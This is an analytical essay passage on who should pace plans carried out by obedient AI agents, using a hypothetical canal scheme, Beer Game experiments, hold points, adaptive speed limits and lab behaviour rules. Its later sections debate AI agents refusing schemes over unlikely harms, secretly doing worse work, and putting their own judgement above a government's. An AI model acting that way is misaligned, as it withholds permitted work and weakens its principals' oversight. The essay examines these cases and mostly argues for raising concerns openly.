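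Better information didn't solve the problem in another experiment. Sterman (1989), in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, had 49 people, including economists and company presidents, each manage an economy's supply of capital equipment on a computer. The screen showed all the equipment on order, and nobody else made decisions. Players could stop ordering immediately but couldn't cancel orders they had already placed. After a single rise in demand, the average score was 31 times worse than the best possible, or about 23 times worse without one extreme result. In a typical trial, the player saw the excess coming and cut orders to zero, but earlier orders kept arriving, and the surplus equipment took 24 simulated years to wear out.

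Recent language-model agents do better than students at the Beer Game on average. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compares agents playing all four roles with more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. Without special preparation, GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower than the students', and the small model Qwen-3 4B had costs 77% lower. Adding shared information and a spending limit raised the best saving to 80%. Earlier models' costs were about twice the students'.

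The averages hide large differences between runs, even though customer demand was the same in every run:

| Model | Average cost over 30 runs | Worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

Differences in orders grew further up the supply chain and over the weeks, as small early deviations affected stocks and deliveries. Taking a majority vote of 100 answers for each decision didn't steady the agents. Long and colleagues conclude that the problem is the ordering policy, because the agents overreact to shortages and can neglect beer already on the way. Telling the agents how much was on the way helped little and often made the swings worse. Sharing such information among people does reduce the swings, though it doesn't end them, according to an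 earlier study by Croson and Donohue cited in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025).

These were fairly small models, and a stronger one may keep better track of its orders. Further training on the costs of the whole chain also made the agents steadier. A simpler remedy was a fixed budget that kept any agent from placing a huge order when it ran short. This budget cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. The ministry's equivalent would be a yearly limit on how much water the agents may pump, which would hold even when the last harvest seems to justify pumping more.

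## Who should set the pace when the executor only obeys

A yearly limit on pumping works only if somebody sets it. When people carried out the ministry's plans, much of the limiting happened without anyone deciding on it. Pipes arrived late, crews could dig only so many canals in a season, and a district engineer with doubts might leave a file at the bottom of the pile. When the ministry noticed the salt in year 4 of the ten-year rollout, 600 villages had been spared only because they still had no canal.

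This friction acted as an unplanned pause. It delayed sound schemes as much as flawed ones, and also delayed repairs, as when Kazakhstan's farms waited years for stubble seeders. It also failed to slow a plan when a government pushed hard enough, as on the steppe. So agents that remove friction take away an unreliable protection, but someone now has to decide on pauses that used to happen by accident. That could be the principal, an outside authority such as a regulator or a parliament, or the agents themselves.

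### The principal: hold points and staggered starts

The principal is the obvious choice to set the pace. It knows what the plan is for, has to answer for the result, and can pause its own agents without waiting for a new law. For example, it can add a sentence to their instructions telling them to stop after the first fifty villages.

A large scheme may need more than one hold point, because some flaws appear only at scale. Connecting ten villages can reveal whether the water leaves too much salt, but the drains may not overflow downstream until 400 are connected. Suppose the ministry connects 1% of the villages, then 10%, then 40% and then all of them, and waits out the four-year harm lag after every stage except the last. The three waits take twelve years in total, while the agents' work takes two.

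The table compares this schedule with four others. The agents connect 500 villages a year whenever they are working.

| Schedule | Last village connected | Average wait for water | Villages connected when the salt shows (year 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Year 2 | 1.0 year | 1,000 |
| One four-year pause, after 50 villages | Year 6 | 4.8 years | 50 |
| Four-year pauses at 1%, 10% and 40% | Year 14 | 11.0 years | 10 |
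| One-week pauses at 1%, 10% and 40% | Just after year 2 | 1.0 year | 1,000 |
| Five regions, starting two years apart | Year 8.4 | 4.2 years | 400 |

If the design is sound, the villages lose almost 10,000 village-years of water with the three long pauses, compared with 3,800 with the single pause. The second and third pauses are harder to justify than the first. If the first ten villages stay healthy and the chance of a remaining flaw falls from 20% to 5%, the loss from a flaw would have to be 76 years of water, up from 16, to justify another four-year pause. A ministry therefore needs a specific reason for a later hold point, such as doubt about how much water the river can supply. If soil probes can reveal the problem after one year, the three pauses take three years instead of twelve, and the average wait for water falls to 3.5 years.

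The one-week pauses copy a common practice in software, where a company releases an update to 1% of its users and widens the release over days or weeks. That works for faults that appear quickly, as when OpenAI took about two days to see that its GPT-4o update had gone wrong. But no field can show salt after a week, so the canals would pass all three checks and the ministry would have a reassuring record that contained no evidence about salt.

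With staggered starts, the agents finish one region quickly and begin the next two years later. This spares as many villages at year 4 as the old ten-year rollout did, and brings water slightly sooner. It also helps the ministry tell salt from drought, because salt would appear first in the region finished first. Thalidomide's introduction was also staggered, by accident, because the United States had not approved it when doctors elsewhere found the harm.

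One weakness of staggered starts is that the next region starts on schedule even if nobody has looked at the results. If the ministry takes a year to respond to the salt, the agents will have finished a third region by then and connected 600 villages. At a hold point, the agents do nothing until somebody tells them to continue, so a slow response delays the water but commits no more villages.

### What to do during the pause

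The principal can use a pause to prepare as well as to watch. Tewari, who works at a firm that invests in AI companies, makes this argument about businesses adopting AI. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, compares deploying a system now, running a pilot and waiting. In the second period of the model, the firm sees how good AI has become, M, and decides again. Full deployment costs I and brings in AkM, where A is the size of the opportunity and k the firm's own know-how. A pilot costs p and adds ℓ to the know-how, so its value is

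$$P = -p + \delta\,E\left[\max\left(0,\; A(k+\ell)M - I\right)\right]$$

where δ discounts the second period. The firm can walk away after the pilot, so it never loses more than p. The value of waiting is given by the same formula with p and ℓ set to zero. A firm that deploys at once earns money immediately, but its installed system captures only a share ρ of the later improvement in AI.

In one of Tewari's illustrations, the firm expects AI to become 1.8 times as good. If ρ is 20%, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting is worth 0.014 and immediate deployment is worth −0.098. If ρ is 80%, immediate deployment is the best choice, worth 0.358. The break-even share is about 48%, but it rises to about 73% if the firm expects AI to become 2.4 times as good. Faster progress can therefore be a reason to start a pilot now and commit later.

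The model is less relevant to slow harm than its title suggests. The firm learns from the pilot how to use a technology, but not whether it is dangerous. All the numbers are illustrative, and the reason to delay is that something better may come along. But two pieces of Tewari's advice apply to the ministry. The first is to build know-how that will still be useful if the design changes. If the ministry uses the first fifty villages to train soil testers and set up good harvest records, it keeps both even if it abandons the canals. The second is to decide in advance which result will lead to full deployment and which will end the pilot.

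It is hard to keep to a decision to pause. A minister who has promised water before an election can cancel a hold point as easily as he ordered it, and the agents will obey both instructions. Khrushchev could have stopped to check the soil after the first season's plowing, but a good harvest gave him reason to go on.

### An outside authority: a limit that moves with the evidence

A principal may also gain more from speed than society does. Acemoglu and Lensman found that private firms would adopt a risky technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A regulator could correct this with a tax, a fixed ceiling or a limit on growth, but it often knows less about the technology than the firm does.

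Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, work out the best policy in that position. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner learned only by waiting, and Gans mainly considered learning by doing. Koh and Sanguanmoo combine the two, so what people know depends both on how widely they use the technology and on how much time has passed. Wide use over a long period can reveal problems that wide use or a long period alone would not. For example, ten villages watched for ten years and 1,000 villages watched for one year could both look healthy, even if 1,000 villages would be in trouble after ten years.

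Their answer is an *adaptive speed limit*. In each period t, the regulator sets a highest permitted level of use. The firm pays nothing for staying at or below that level and may not go above it. To find the limit, the regulator works out how far it would expand the technology if it were in charge itself:

$$\max\; E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta^{t-1}V(\mu_t,\ell_t)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell_t \ge \ell_{t-1}$$

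Here V is society's expected payoff in one period, μ is the current belief that the technology is beneficial, ℓ is the level of use and β is the discount factor. The constraint means use can never be reduced. In each period the regulator raises the limit or leaves it unchanged, depending on the evidence so far.

For the irrigation scheme, the limit might be 50 villages for the first four years. It would then rise to 1,000 if the fields were still healthy and stay at 50 if they were not. A hold point is therefore one form of adaptive speed limit. A fixed limit of 100 villages a year would only reproduce the old friction.

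The first of two theorems is that no policy has a better worst case for society than the adaptive limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare policies by their worst cases because the regulator doesn't know what the firm has privately learned or exactly how the firm's interests differ from society's.

The argument relies on the firm being more willing to gamble than society. Suppose a full rollout is worth 1 to society if the design is sound and −5 if it is flawed, and the firm bears only half of any loss. At a 20% chance of a flaw, society expects to lose 0.2 while the firm expects to gain 0.3, so the firm wants to go ahead when society would rather stop. If private information persuades even this firm to stay below the limit, society should on average be better off as a result. So the regulator only needs to set a maximum speed and can let the firm go slower.

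The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to its policy. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive limit is the only policy that provides the same guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it partway through. Under other policies, a firm might change its behaviour now to win softer rules later, or the regulator might no longer want to enforce a rule once the technology had spread. This matters for large plans because, as Collingridge feared, people come to depend on what has been built. A regulator that has threatened heavy fines may find it hard to impose them when hundreds of villages rely on the canals.

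The guarantees depend on assumptions that many plans don't meet. Expansion is irreversible in the model, so the limit would be too strict for software that a company can withdraw in a day. A technology in the model is also either good at every scale or bad at every scale, which doesn't fit a river that can supply 600 villages but not 1,000. The regulator must be able to see how far the firm has expanded and enforce the limit. An inspector can count canals, but may not hear about a new eligibility rule until an agency's agents have applied it to a million people. The best worst case may still be bad if the regulator knows very little.

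Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them. They also think it may be too early for any such policy on AI. But they show that their results hold when extra time lets people make the technology safer as well as learn about it. For the ministry, making it safer could mean laying drains before the next villages are connected.

### When rivals are also waiting for results

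Competition is another reason to want an outside authority. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, study a race in which investors, one after another, put money into a technology that may not work. The results of each investment arrive only after a fixed lag, Δ, and only the first success earns anything. The attraction of investing at time t is

$$\mu_t = p_t\,\exp\left(-\lambda\int_{t-\Delta}^{t}k_s\,ds\right)$$

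where p_t is the belief that the technology works, k_s is the amount invested at time s and λ is the success rate. The exponential is the chance that, if the technology works, none of the experiments already under way will succeed first.

The competing investors behave exactly as a single funding agency would when there is no lag. If there is one, they invest the same total but too much of it early. The agency can hold back some of its money until earlier results are in, while each investor in the race has only one chance to invest.

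A long lag can also make competitors stop. In one of the paper's examples, the lag is one year and investors start with a 40% belief that the technology works. By the paper's formula, they invest as much as they can for just under half a year, then nothing until the first results arrive, because too many rival experiments are already under way. They stop for fear of losing the race, not for safety. In this model, the delayed news is of a success, and no investment harms anyone. A race may therefore produce pauses, but only by accident, as the old friction did. If two provinces were competing for one grain contract, each would have a reason to connect its villages before the soil results were in, and only an authority over both could make them wait.

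That authority may have rivals of its own. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator that promises to cap the monthly risk of losing control over AI and also to delay development by no more than the leading developer's lead over a rival. In the main scenario, safety research needs at least 17 months to bring the risk under the cap, and development can last at most 30 months (18 months at full speed plus a 12-month lead). If safety research is half as productive as estimated, bringing the risk under the cap alone takes about 34 months, and the regulator can't keep both promises. A ministry worried about salt in its fields could face a different danger but the same kind of time limit, since a four-year soil trial is of little use if a neighbouring country will take the river's water in two years.

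### The agents: objecting without being slow

Human executors could object to a plan as well as carry it out slowly. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that soldiers and civil servants help to restrain a US president because they have their own values, a duty to the law and a fear of prosecution. Government AI systems could be completely obedient, with no career or conscience to worry about, and could act "in unison at superhuman speeds". The article is mainly about abuse of power, such as prosecuting only political opponents, but an honest mistake also spreads further when nobody questions the plan, as a district engineer might by asking why the soil report is missing.

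Agents could raise some of these objections themselves. They can read every soil report while they build, they have no promotion to lose, and a question from them might delay the work by an hour. Their developers already publish rules for such situations. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, although Anthropic admits that training doesn't always achieve this. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is a similar document, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains its reasoning. The table compares the Claude document with the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec.

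| | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | Avoid actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even on request | Control side effects and stay within bounds |
| Concerns | Say so, then usually respect the user's decision; openly refuse serious wrongs | Ask clarifying questions and express uncertainty |
| Instructions | Give businesses the benefit of the doubt, but less of it as the potential harm grows | Follow a chain of command among OpenAI, developers and users |

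Anthropic also treats too much caution as a failure. It doesn't want Claude to refuse reasonable requests because of very unlikely harms, or to keep checking in during simple tasks. It also rules out secret foot-dragging, so if Claude decides to do only part of a job, it should say so rather than quietly do worse work. This is better than what the engineer does when he buries a file, because the ministry at least learns that there is an objection.

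Neither document settles what to do about the canals. Nobody has told the agents that the design is flawed, and they may believe in it as firmly as the ministry does. Almost any large dam or canal scheme "could" cause irreversible harm, so an agent that read Anthropic's rule broadly would refuse them all. If it instead waited for strong evidence of harm, it would connect all 1,000 villages. An agent trying to control side effects might ask for a soil test, but only if it had thought of salt as a risk.

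Dividing the work among agents makes this harder, because an agent told to order pipes sees only that order. When one copy of Claude directs others, Anthropic wants those copies to treat it much as they would treat a business or user giving instructions. The directing copy may then be the only one that sees the whole plan.

People disagree about how much discretion an agent should have even when it sees the problem. An elected government has the authority to accept some risk to its fields in return for water, and an agent that slows a lawful order puts its own judgement in place of the government's. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* objects to Anthropic's comparison of Claude with a senior professional. Professionals earn discretion by being accountable, since they can lose their licence or their job, and Claude faces nothing similar. The same model may also work for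 many governments, so one mistaken belief about salt could lead it to hold up good schemes in all of them, whereas human engineers would probably make different mistakes.

On the other hand, an agent that never holds back will carry out a flawed order as fast as a sound one. A ministry that overlooked the salt would have no chance to reconsider before the agent made the last connection.

How much an agent's objection should count depends partly on what happens when the objection is wrong. Imagine that 20 out of 100 plans are flawed, and that agents raise an alarm about 90% of the flawed plans and 20% of the sound ones. They would raise 18 justified alarms and 16 false ones. If every alarm stopped the work for four years, 16 sound plans would lose four years of benefits. If an alarm stopped the work for only a week while an official with the power to act decided what to do, the false alarms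 would do very little harm and the official would still hear about all 18 flawed plans. These made-up figures support an agent that stops to ask much more strongly than one that decides for itself how long a province should wait.

But asking helps only if the principal is willing to listen. By Shang's count, twelve people openly opposed the official plan at the Sanmenxia symposium, and the government built the dam anyway. A warning from an AI agent would probably not have stopped it either.

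### Approval in advance

LawAI wants an outside authority to decide whether obedient systems may start work. Congress would list certain high-risk uses, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military operations. Using AI for these purposes would be illegal by default, with exceptions for testing and for narrow systems. To use a more general system, the president would have to send Congress a detailed proposal with test results and safeguards, and Congress would vote on it. Congress could approve a small deployment first and expand it as confidence grew, or give the approval an expiry date.

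The article accepts that a gridlocked Congress might weaken the government's ability to act, and recommends giving Congress its own AI research office. It would also let many agencies use AI without a vote, so an irrigation scheme would probably not need one.

Even if it were, Congress would be approving the AI system, not each plan it later carried out. A well-tested system that follows every law could still salt the soil of 1,000 villages, because a badly designed canal is usually legal. To catch this kind of mistake, a legislature would have to attach the hold point to the plan. It could pay for the first fifty villages and withhold the rest of the money until it had seen the soil results. LawAI points out that US law already forbids federal employees to spend more than Congress has approved, so such a limit would need no new power over AI.
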